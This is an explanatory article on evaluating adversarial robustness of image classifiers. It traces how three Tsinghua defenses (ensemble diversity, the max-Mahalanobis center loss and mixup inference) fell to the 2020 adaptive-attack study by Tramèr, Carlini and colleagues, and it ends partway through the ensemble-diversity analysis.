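# Three Tsinghua defenses under adaptive attacks: ensemble diversity, mixup inference and the max-Mahalanobis center loss

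## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In image recognition, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. The researchers added small, computed perturbations to photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and the network then labelled them "ostrich". Researchers have since proposed many defenses, and others have broken most of them soon after publication.

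Three of those defenses came from a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing that included Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) trained several networks together so that an image that fools one is less likely to fool the others. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) replaced the usual training loss with one that gathers each class around a preset point. *Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019) instead changed the prediction step, averaging a network's outputs over blends of the input with other images. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) attacked all three along with ten other defenses and reduced the accuracy of each to well below the reported figure. Both sides measured accuracy under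 attack, so the dispute is about how to measure it.

### Class scores and the perturbation budget

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. MNIST, an easier collection, has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits.

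From these numbers a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training usually adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true class y:

L(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

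Suppose a classifier assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to three classes. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and if the first class is the true one, the loss is 0.41. An attacker looks for a change to the image that raises the loss and flips the prediction. For example, if a perturbation shifts the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0, the probabilities become 0.41, 0.49 and 0.10, the loss rises to 0.90, and the classifier predicts the second class.

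The attacker must stay within a perturbation budget, written ε. In most of the work discussed here, ε caps the ℓ∞ distance between the original and the altered image, which is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, about 0.031, no colour value may change by more than eight of the 255 steps of an ordinary digital image, but all 3,072 values may change at once. Real attackers need not respect this limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the setting highly limited but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails in it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

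That so small a budget suffices is surprising at first. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it with a linear score, w·x, in which each input value has a weight. The attacker's best move is to raise every value with a positive weight by ε and lower every value with a negative weight by ε. If there are n values and the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.031, that comes to

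0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.95,

nearly the whole gap between the first two logits in the example above. Random noise does much less, because its pushes mostly cancel. If a coin toss decided whether each value went up or down by 0.031, and every weight had size 0.01, the score would typically move by only about 0.017.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the loss responds to each input value, then in a single step moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images.

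### Projected gradient descent

One step is a crude search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a many-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual yardstick. It repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇L gives, for each input value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose. The sign keeps only the direction, so each value moves by exactly the step size α, up or down. Proj then pulls back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.)

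The results depend heavily on the attack's settings. With a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255, a pixel value can move from its original value to the limit in four steps. With α = 0.1/255, ten steps cover only an eighth of that distance, so the attack stops far too early. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks at ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, and they recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack succeeds on more images.

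PGD usually starts at a random point inside the budget, because the loss surface has many peaks and the starting point determines which one the search climbs. Restarts repeat the search from new random points, and the attack succeeds if any run does. On a single MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 93.2% with 40 steps and one start, 91.8% with 100 steps and one start, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

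The attacker must also choose what to optimize. An untargeted attack pushes the image out of its true class and accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted attack pushes it towards one chosen class. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy case to show that targeted attacks can work better. The input can only move left or right, and there are three classes. At the far left, one wrong class overtakes the true class. Towards the right, the other wrong class scores higher but never overtakes it. An untargeted search that starts on the right moves to the right-hand edge and gets stuck there, with the classification still correct. From a random start it fails half the time, and with two random starts it still fails a quarter of the time. Running two targeted searches, one for each wrong class, always finds a misclassification.

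Gowal and colleagues used this idea to build a multi-targeted attack. It takes each wrong class t in turn, maximizes the difference z_t − z_y, and succeeds if any attempt works. They proved that it finds the best possible perturbation for linear classifiers. They have no such proof for deep networks, and they could construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better. The attack cut the accuracy of the Mądry lab's public CIFAR-10 model to 44.03%, which put it first on the lab's public ranking of attacks.

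### What the attacker knows

A robustness claim needs a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. In the mixup inference paper, Pang, Xu and Zhu distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge.

- An oblivious attacker does not know that a defense exists and builds adversarial examples against the undefended model.
- A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters of the model or the defense, though they may be able to query it.
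- A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense. If the defense draws random numbers at prediction time, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draw.

An attacker can fool a network without access to it, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues found this even between networks with different layer sizes or different training data. In one of their MNIST tests, examples made for one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another, while random noise of larger average size caused no errors. The ensemble diversity defense is meant to make the members of an ensemble less alike, because similar models share more of their weaknesses.

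Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples to make it more robust. Their measurements on this single network at ε = 8/255 show how much the attacker's knowledge changes the result.

| Network on which the attacker computed gradients | Attack | Accuracy of the hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 87.3% |
| a normally trained version | PGD, 7 steps | 86.0% |
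| an independently trained hardened copy | PGD, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| the hardened network itself | FGSM, 1 step | 56.1% |
| the hardened network itself | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| the hardened network itself | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The 86.0% is in effect the oblivious result. Someone who stopped there would conclude that the network was almost immune.

Security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, which assumes that an opponent knows everything about a system except its keys. Carlini and colleagues apply it to classifiers, and call resistance to an attacker unaware of the defense "an absolute bare-minimum". This oblivious setting had gained some standing from Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which included what it called a zero-knowledge adversary. In February 2019 Carlini, now writing with other co-authors, reported that he and Wagner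 regretted not making clear that they had used the setting only to show that some defenses failed even there. They asked others to stop citing the 2017 paper to support evaluations in the oblivious setting. Seven months later the mixup inference paper cited it for that purpose, and ran its main comparisons with other defenses in that setting.

An attacker with white-box access to a model's weights can still run standard PGD with default settings, without considering how the particular defense might fail. In an adaptive attack, the attacker considers this first, then changes the objective, the gradients or the search to suit the defense.

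### Why robust accuracy is an upper limit

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. The true figure is the share that the model would classify correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on this figure because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so a weak attack can make even a poor defense look robust.

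Accuracy under random noise can be much higher than accuracy under attack. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. With far smaller perturbations computed against the network, it got none right. Testing with noise alone would therefore have greatly overstated the robustness of an undefended model.

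The true figure usually can't be computed exactly, because that would mean searching every permitted version of every image. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound for some networks, but *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy* set such methods aside as often slow and hard to scale, and the Tsinghua defenses rest on attack results. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker has to find only one that does. It is therefore sensible to run several different attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks published in 2020, later made this routine.

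PGD may deserve more trust than this suggests, at least on normally trained networks and networks trained on PGD examples. In tests on these networks, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This pattern may not hold for a defense that changes the loss, the architecture or how predictions are made, and Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest against every model.

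### Gradient masking

PGD follows the model's gradient to search for adversarial examples. A model exhibits gradient masking when adversarial examples exist but its gradients don help an attacker find them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the name for a category of defenses. For example, suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress, even though an image that rounds differently may easily fool the network.

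Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on gradients that were missing, randomized or numerically useless. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, mostly by substituting a better estimate of the gradient.

A paper's own results can show signs of gradient masking. A many-step attack such as PGD should beat a one-step attack such as FGSM, so if FGSM does more damage, PGD's search is probably stuck. White-box attacks should also beat black-box ones, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. When transferred examples succeed where direct attacks fail, adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead the direct attacks to them. In one experiment in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, a supposedly hardened model misclassified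 up to 71.25% of the examples that attackers had built on a substitute model. It is also a warning sign if random search finds errors that PGD missed.

Accuracy should also fall as ε grows, and eventually reach zero. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into the same flat grey, so a classifier can do no better than guess, with about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. At ε = 1 the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. Mądry and colleagues noticed an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which is impossible against a competent attack.

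Passing these checks does not prove that a defense is robust. Athalye and colleagues say that the signs may not cover every case, and Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defenses would pass their entire checklist.

### Adversarial training and its price

One defense had kept most of its reported robustness through all this. Adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

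min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation. The inner maximization is an attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch, updates the weights on the results, and repeats with the next batch.

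Adversarial training needs a strong inner attack. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at a large ε learned to classify those examples correctly but had no robustness against PGD. Athalye and colleagues broke many other defenses in 2018, but they could not invalidate the claims for adversarial training with PGD, and they measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 47%.

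Even so, 47% is less than half, and adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on these images after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also takes more computation. Each PGD step needs a full pass forward and backward through the network, so training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as normal training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) listed 5,418 minutes for training a CIFAR-10 model with seven-step PGD, against 780 for normal training. On ImageNet, a far larger image collection, one team had used 128 high-end graphics processors.

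Shafahi and colleagues cut training time on CIFAR-10 to 785 minutes by using one gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. Robust accuracy stayed about the same, at 46.8% under 20-step PGD, but clean accuracy was still only 86.0%. *Fast is better than free* (2020) objected that the method still took over ten hours on CIFAR-10, where standard training could finish in minutes.

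The mixup inference paper lists extra computation and lower clean accuracy as the drawbacks of adversarial training. A defense that avoided both would have been very welcome in 2019, and the Tsinghua papers presented theirs as doing so. The paper on the max-Mahalanobis center loss claims robustness with "little extra computation" and clean accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training. For ensemble diversity, the added matrix operations grow with the cube of the number of networks, which adds little computation when an ensemble has only a few members. Pang and his co-authors also knew that earlier defenses had failed. In the papers on mixup inference and the center loss, they report tests against attacks that they had adapted to the defense themselves.

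## How the 2020 study tested thirteen defenses

By 2020 nearly every new defense paper included some kind of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues put the share at close to zero in 2017 and a third in 2018. They examined thirteen defenses to see whether better testing had led to defenses that work, and concluded that it had not, because they got past all thirteen.

### The studies of 2017 and 2018

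Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2020 study, had also co-written two earlier studies like it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, he and David Wagner tested ten methods for spotting adversarial examples, so that a system could reject them instead of having to classify them correctly. Six did much worse than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. Against attacks tailored to each method, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

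One method gave an MNIST network an eleventh class, reserved for adversarial examples. The network detected 98.5% of the examples made against an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the network with the extra class. The attack succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were on average only 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. In these attacks, the most obvious objective often made a defense look far stronger than it was.

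The 2020 study reused two techniques that Athalye and colleagues had mostly relied on to break seven of nine defenses in 2018. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the defense unchanged to get its output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function with similar output replaced that step. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomness by averaging gradients over many random draws. For example, one defense switched off neurons at random, and its inventors had tested it only with a one-step attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step of their attack, corrected a numerical fault, and cut the defense's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

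Defenders then began to copy such attacks without asking how to change them for a new defense. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the earlier attack papers were partly to blame, because they usually presented only the final, successful attack and left out how the attackers found it and what failed first. The 2020 paper therefore describes the whole process for each defense, including unsuccessful attempts. Its attacks needed no new techniques.

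### Choosing the defenses

Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, which meant that independent reviewers had found them interesting and sound. Each defense also had to illustrate some idea clearly. If two defenses rested on the same idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, the study included only one. Twelve of the thirteen are for image classifiers and one is for speech recognition.

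Tramèr and colleagues reported every defense they had initially selected, even though they later found that some of the thirteen failed in similar ways. The thirteen were not a random sample, however, so the fact that all of them failed does not establish a failure rate for the whole field. Results also influenced the selection in at least one case, when the team added a second ensemble defense, based on error-correcting codes, because ensemble diversity had turned out not to be robust.

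Three of the thirteen came from the Tsinghua group.

| Defense | Authors | Conference | Affiliation on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | Tianyu Pang, Kun Xu, Chao Du, Ning Chen, Jun Zhu | ICML 2019 | Tsinghua |
| Max-Mahalanobis center loss | Pang, Xu, Yinpeng Dong, Du, Chen, Zhu | ICLR 2020 | Tsinghua; RealAI |
| Mixup inference | Pang, Xu, Zhu | ICLR 2020 | Tsinghua; RealAI |

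RealAI is a Beijing AI company. Neither paper indicates which authors worked there, and the printed email addresses all belong to Tsinghua.

Researchers had tried ensembles as a defense for years, mostly without success, and ensemble diversity looked like one of the strongest attempts. Pang and colleagues designed it so that the networks all predict the right class but spread their remaining probability differently over the wrong ones.

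The attackers chose the center loss to represent the many defenses that replace softmax cross-entropy in training. They expected it to be a strong candidate because it strengthened a defense that Pang, Du and Zhu had published in 2018. The 2018 version also had preset centers, but its loss contained a softmax and so depended only on how the class scores compared with one another. Pang and colleagues dropped the softmax from the training loss to pull the features of each class together directly.

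Mixup inference interested Tramèr and colleagues because it uses random numbers at prediction time. Most attacks rely on a model always giving the same answer to the same image. Against a randomized defense, an attacker has to judge a perturbation by how often it works, which makes it hard to pick the best of several attempts. Mixup inference also blends the input with a quite different image, and Pang and colleagues had argued that this hinders adaptive attacks more than adding noise that stays close to the original.

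### The procedure

For each defense, Tramèr and colleagues worked through roughly the same steps.

1. Read the paper and look for odd results and missing attacks.
2. Read the source code, which was public or available on request for all thirteen defenses.
3. Write down hypotheses about why the defense might fail, and try them out in quick experiments.
4. Write the simplest objective that expresses what the attacker wants.
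5. Choose a method of optimizing it, run the attack, and revise the objective or the method in light of the result.
6. Record the lessons for future evaluations.

The defense based on error-correcting codes trains a set of networks, each of which answers a yes-or-no question about the image. Every class has its own pattern of answers, and the system picks the class whose pattern fits best. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a perturbation limit that lets an attacker turn any image grey. They took this as a sign of gradient masking, although the defenders had cited the same accuracy curve as evidence against it. They found a likely cause in the code, which squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm and applied softmax, after which the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. With a computer's limited precision,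 this chain produces unreliable gradients.

The attackers removed the squeezing step and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with an objective based on the difference between class scores. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points, and counted an attack as successful if any step fooled the system, even if the last one did not. This reduced accuracy to less than 5%, compared with the reported 57%.

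The 2020 study traced another odd result to a difference in an attack's implementation that resembled a bug. A 2019 paper proposing a detector had tested it using PGD with two objectives that normally perform within a few percentage points of each other. One succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other more than 32%. The paper's version of PGD left out the sign function, so its steps became tiny whenever the gradient was tiny, as it often is for cross-entropy when a model is confident.

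Deciding when to stop an attack is harder. One defense used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues stopped after reducing accuracy to 11% for one version and 37% for the other. They thought accuracy was unlikely to fall much further because the defense and the attack were both simple and the detectors behaved like other robust models. Doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten restarts had also improved the attack by only one percentage point.

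### Six themes and a rule of simplicity

The general rule is to stay as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable objective and to add complications only when simpler attacks fail, because the failure of a simple attack is easier to diagnose. For the 2019 detector, the defenders had built an adaptive attack that summed four loss terms, which are hard to optimize at once. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial example that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then searched for a blend of it with the original image that the detector would accept. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the examples.

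Under this rule they list six themes. The first is to attack the full defense, including any processing of the image before classification. One defense compressed images before classifying them, but its original evaluation used examples made against a classifier without the compression. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the gradient computation, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as for an undefended model.

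The second theme is to find and target any part of a complicated defense that matters more than the rest. One classifier combined four terms into a score for each class, but only one term varied much between classes. An attack on that term alone cut accuracy to below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The next two themes concern the attack's objective. An attacker can adapt it to make the problem easier, such as by aiming at each wrong class in turn. Against a detector, imitating the network's internal features for an ordinary image of another class often helps, because anything the detector computes from those features then looks normal. The objective should also be consistent, meaning that improving it should bring the attack closer to success. The original attack on the second version of the defense with one detector per class raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which it could do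 by raising every score equally, leaving the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the target's score relative to the others, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

The fifth theme is that even a good objective needs a suitable optimizer, with enough steps and restarts. The k-winners-take-all defense makes a network's output jump after tiny changes to the input, so the gradient at any one point is nearly useless. The attackers averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations of the image and reduced accuracy to 0%.

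The last theme is that defenders who add adversarial training should train against a strong adaptive attack. The adversarially trained version of k-winners-take-all had a reported accuracy of 50.0%, but the same attack reduced it to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training alone would have achieved.

In the overview table of the 2020 paper, only ensemble diversity and mixup inference have a single theme. The theme is the choice of optimizer and settings for ensemble diversity, and attacking the full defense, including the blending, for mixup inference. The center loss has two themes, adapting the objective and choosing the optimizer. By this classification, the three Tsinghua defenses required fairly modest changes to standard attacks.

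### What the attackers claimed

Tramèr and colleagues use "circumvented" to mean that they substantially reduced a defense's reported accuracy, though they did not aim for 0%. The term therefore covers very different outcomes for the Tsinghua defenses, whose final accuracy was 0% for ensemble diversity, under 0.5% for the center loss and 43.9% for mixup inference. They add that most of the thirteen defenses were no more robust than a baseline model.

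They mainly asked whether the original evaluations had been adequate. They tested each defense against the threat model for which its authors had claimed robustness, which was white-box in every case. They say that a defender needs a strong adaptive evaluation to show that a technique helps, but that some versions may well do so. One of their experiments supports this possibility. A defense called ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, and a network trained on such images kept about 10% accuracy at ε = 8/255 even without the reconstruction step, although it had no adversarial training.

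The 2020 study wrongly states that the center loss paper has no analysis of adaptive attacks. Pang and colleagues had run PGD with objectives built from the center loss, though that evaluation may have been too weak.

The attackers also warn against using their attacks as templates, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. They therefore conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

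Before publication, the researchers contacted the developers of every defense and offered code or adversarial examples for checking. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed that the attacks worked. Those of the remaining defense, which the 2020 paper does not name, did not reply to the first message. The developers of mixup inference advised the researchers to test only MI-OL, the variant that draws its blending images from classes other than the predicted one.

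### The NeurIPS reviews

The paper by Tramèr and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS 2020 after mixed first reviews. All three reviewers accepted that the attacks worked.

A reviewer of the study by Tramèr and colleagues asked whether the failures could be turned into a few automated attacks, and why the attackers had not simply used black-box queries against every defense. The reviewer also noted that few of the thirteen defenses relied on adversarial training. This does limit the results, although several defenses had adversarially trained versions.

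A second reviewer, who worked in computer security, wanted a precise account of what each attacker could obtain, such as training data, gradients, class scores or only the final label. The reviewer considered "white-box" too vague on its own, and an attack that needs less access is a stronger result. The reviewer repeated the request after reading the researchers' reply.

The third reviewer doubted that the work was new, since earlier papers had already broken defenses with the same techniques. Tramèr and colleagues had said that the techniques were old and that the problem lay in how people used them. The reviewer also asked how many of the thirteen defenses needed a specially designed attack, given that PGD with better settings broke many of them. This question applies to ensemble diversity, where more steps and larger steps accounted for most of the attack's success. Two reviewers complained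 that too much of the detail was in the supplement, and the third suggested covering fewer defenses in greater depth.

The meta-review also recorded concerns about how Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses and analysed the findings. After the reply and several rounds of discussion, the reviewers tended to agree that the paper was valuable though imperfect, and the conference accepted it.

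## Ensemble diversity and attacks that had not converged

An ensemble combines several networks, usually by averaging their class probabilities. Networks trained separately on the same images tend to learn similar features, so an adversarial example that fools one often fools the others and the ensemble as a whole. Pang and colleagues designed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training to make the networks differ. It trains them together and adds a loss term that rewards them for assigning different probabilities to the incorrect classes.

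Earlier research mostly considered an ensemble diverse if its members misclassified different images. That definition suited weak classifiers, but deep networks classify nearly every training image correctly, and pushing them to make different mistakes would make them less accurate. ADP therefore leaves the true label out of its diversity measure, so that all the members can still predict it.

### Measuring disagreement

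For each member k, take its probabilities on every class except the true one and scale this list of numbers so that their squares add up to 1. Call the result uₖ. The products of these lists form the Gram matrix G, with entries Gᵢⱼ = uᵢ · uⱼ, and the ensemble diversity is its determinant:

ED = det G

With two members this reduces to ED = 1 − c², where c = u₁ · u₂. The diversity is 0 when both spread their remaining probability in the same way (c = 1), and 1 when they put it on entirely separate wrong labels (c = 0). If each spreads its remainder evenly over three wrong labels and they share one, c is 1/3 and the diversity is 8/9.

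With more members, the determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the lists. The volume is zero if any list is a weighted sum of the others, and reaches its maximum of 1 only if all the edges are at right angles. Because probabilities cannot be negative, right angles mean that no two members give any probability to the same wrong label.

For an image with true label y, ADP training minimizes

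Σₖ [−log Fₖ(y)] − α · H(F̄) − β · log ED

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of every member, and Fₖ(y) is the probability that member k gives to the true label. F̄ is the average of the members' predictions. Its entropy, H(F̄) = −Σⱼ F̄ⱼ log F̄ⱼ, is high when the average spreads its probability over many classes. α and β weight the two added terms, and Pang and colleagues used α = 2 and β = 0.5.

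The diversity term does nothing without the entropy term. Theorem 1 of the ADP paper states that if α is zero, the best solution is for every member to put all its probability on the true label, as in ordinary training. Because of the scaling, a member that gives 0.7 to the true label and 0.1 to each of three wrong ones has the same scaled list as a member that gives 0.997 to the true label and 0.001 to each wrong one. The diversity is equal, but the cross-entropy falls from 0.357 to 0.003. Training therefore keeps moving probability to the true label until the members' predictions are almost identical.

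The entropy term stops this. If α is above zero and β is zero, Theorem 2 gives an optimum in which all K members assign the same probability p to the true label, and the average spreads the rest evenly over the other L − 1 labels. The value of p follows from

1/p = (α/K) · log[ p(L − 1) / (1 − p) ]

This fixes only the average over the wrong labels, so the members are free to divide those labels among themselves. The diversity term then selects a division without overlap, which exists whenever K divides L − 1. With three members, ten classes and p = 0.7, it looks like this:

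| | True label | Wrong labels 1–3 | Wrong labels 4–6 | Wrong labels 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 each | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 each | 0 |
| Member 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 each |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.033 each | 0.033 each | 0.033 each |

(The value 0.7 keeps the arithmetic simple and would need α of about 1.41. With the tested value of 2, the equation gives about 0.59.)

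If every member instead gave 0.033 to every wrong label, the average, the entropy and the cross-entropy would be the same, but the diversity would be zero. In theory, then, members can disagree without making the ensemble's predictions on unaltered images worse. The method is called adaptive because the division can change from one image to the next. A network might divide its remaining probability between car, frog and ship for one picture of a dog, and between plane, truck and cat for another.

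The theorems assume that training can freely set the predictions on a given image. They do not cover how small changes to the image affect those predictions.

### From disagreement to robustness

The case for ADP as a defense has three premises:

1. Similar networks share adversarial examples.
2. Networks that disagree about the wrong labels share fewer of them.
3. An ensemble whose members share few adversarial examples is robust.

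By 2019 there was good evidence that adversarial examples transfer between networks, and it is plausible that they transfer best between similar ones. The argument that disagreement about wrong labels reduces transfer is weaker. Pang and colleagues reasoned that the wrong labels include every label an attacker could aim for, so if the ensemble members' predictions for those labels differ, an attack on one member should be less likely to work on another. But the diversity term acts on the predictions for the training image, while an attack exploits how the predictions change as the pixels change. Two networks may give the highest probability among the wrong labels to different ones on a clean image, and the same change to the pixels may still raise the probability of "cat" in both.

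Whether the last premise holds depends on the attacker. To measure transfer, a researcher computes an adversarial example against one member alone and tries it on another. If few examples transfer, an attacker who can see only one member will struggle to fool the others. A white-box attacker sees all of them and can follow the gradient of the average to look for one perturbation that works on several members.

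That attacker does not have to fool every member either. Suppose that two of three members give 0.75 to a wrong label and 0.20 to the true one, while the third, almost unaffected by the attack, gives them 0.05 and 0.90. The averages are 0.517 for the wrong label and 0.433 for the true one, so the ensemble misclassifies the image.

### The original tests

The main experiments used ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks, which are small, standard 20-layer image classifiers. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the individual members of the ADP ensemble had higher error rates than ordinary members (9.3% to 9.9%, compared with 8.3% to 8.7%), but the ensemble as a whole had a slightly lower error rate than an ordinary ensemble. Pang and colleagues also trained an ensemble with the entropy term alone.

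| Training of the ensemble | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| Entropy term only | 93.3% | 43.2% | 26.8% |
| Full ADP | 93.4% | 48.4% | 30.4% |

The entropy term alone accounts for about 20 of the 25 percentage points gained at ε = 0.01, and the explicit diversity term added about five. The entropy term's effect resembles label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network to assign a little probability to the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues pointed out that ensembles trained with only the entropy term were already much more diverse than ordinary ones, because the term leaves the members room to differ. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of diversity from that of less confident predictions.

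The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where ADP raised accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 from 11.7% to 18.3%. Pang and colleagues suggested that with 100 classes, the probabilities on wrong labels become too small for the diversity term to work well in training.

They ran seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the momentum iterative method (MIM). BIM is PGD without the random start, and MIM is BIM with a running average of past gradients. Of the other three, one changes a few pixels at a time and two search for the smallest successful perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues gave little weight to the number of attacks, because BIM, PGD and MIM are so alike that a model which stops one will probably stop the others, and FGSM should always be weaker than all three.

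They also noticed that BIM, PGD and MIM had run for only ten steps of size ε/10, so a pixel value could move by at most ε in total. BIM starts from the original image, so it can reach the limit only if the gradient points the same way at all ten steps. PGD starts from a random point, so it may not reach the limit even then. If the best change to a pixel is +ε and the random start puts it at −0.6ε, ten steps bring it no further than +0.4ε. Averaged over random starts, a pixel value can reach at most three quarters of the permitted change in the useful direction.

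This may explain one of the oddities in the results. A random start usually makes an attack stronger, or at least no weaker, but on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, ADP kept 46.6% accuracy under BIM and 48.4% under PGD, which adds a random start to BIM. The gap was wider for the ordinary ensemble, at 18.5% against 23.4%. However, PGD was stronger than BIM on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and very slightly stronger against ADP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02.

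Tramèr and colleagues also found it unlikely that ADP could beat adversarial training. They cited 30.4% for ADP at ε = 0.02 under PGD, against 27.8% for an adversarially trained model under BIM. The results are more mixed when both models face the same attack.

| Attack at ε = 0.02 | ADP | Adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| BIM | 31.0% | 27.8% |
| MIM | 35.9% | 32.7% |

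The suspicion was still reasonable, because ADP had roughly matched adversarial training without using adversarial examples in training, and the ADP paper did not discuss this. ADP's result was comparable partly because the adversarially trained ensemble was a weak baseline. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks with a different recipe. It kept 59.2% accuracy at ε = 0.02 under a PGD attack with 50 steps and five random starts, although its clean accuracy was only 77.2%.

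### Running the attack to convergence

ADP changes only the networks' training loss, and nothing in that loss seemed likely to mask gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues expected standard attacks to work if they ran for long enough. Using the evaluation code and trained weights that Pang and colleagues had released, they attacked the strongest ensemble on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. Each row below adds to the one before.

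| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
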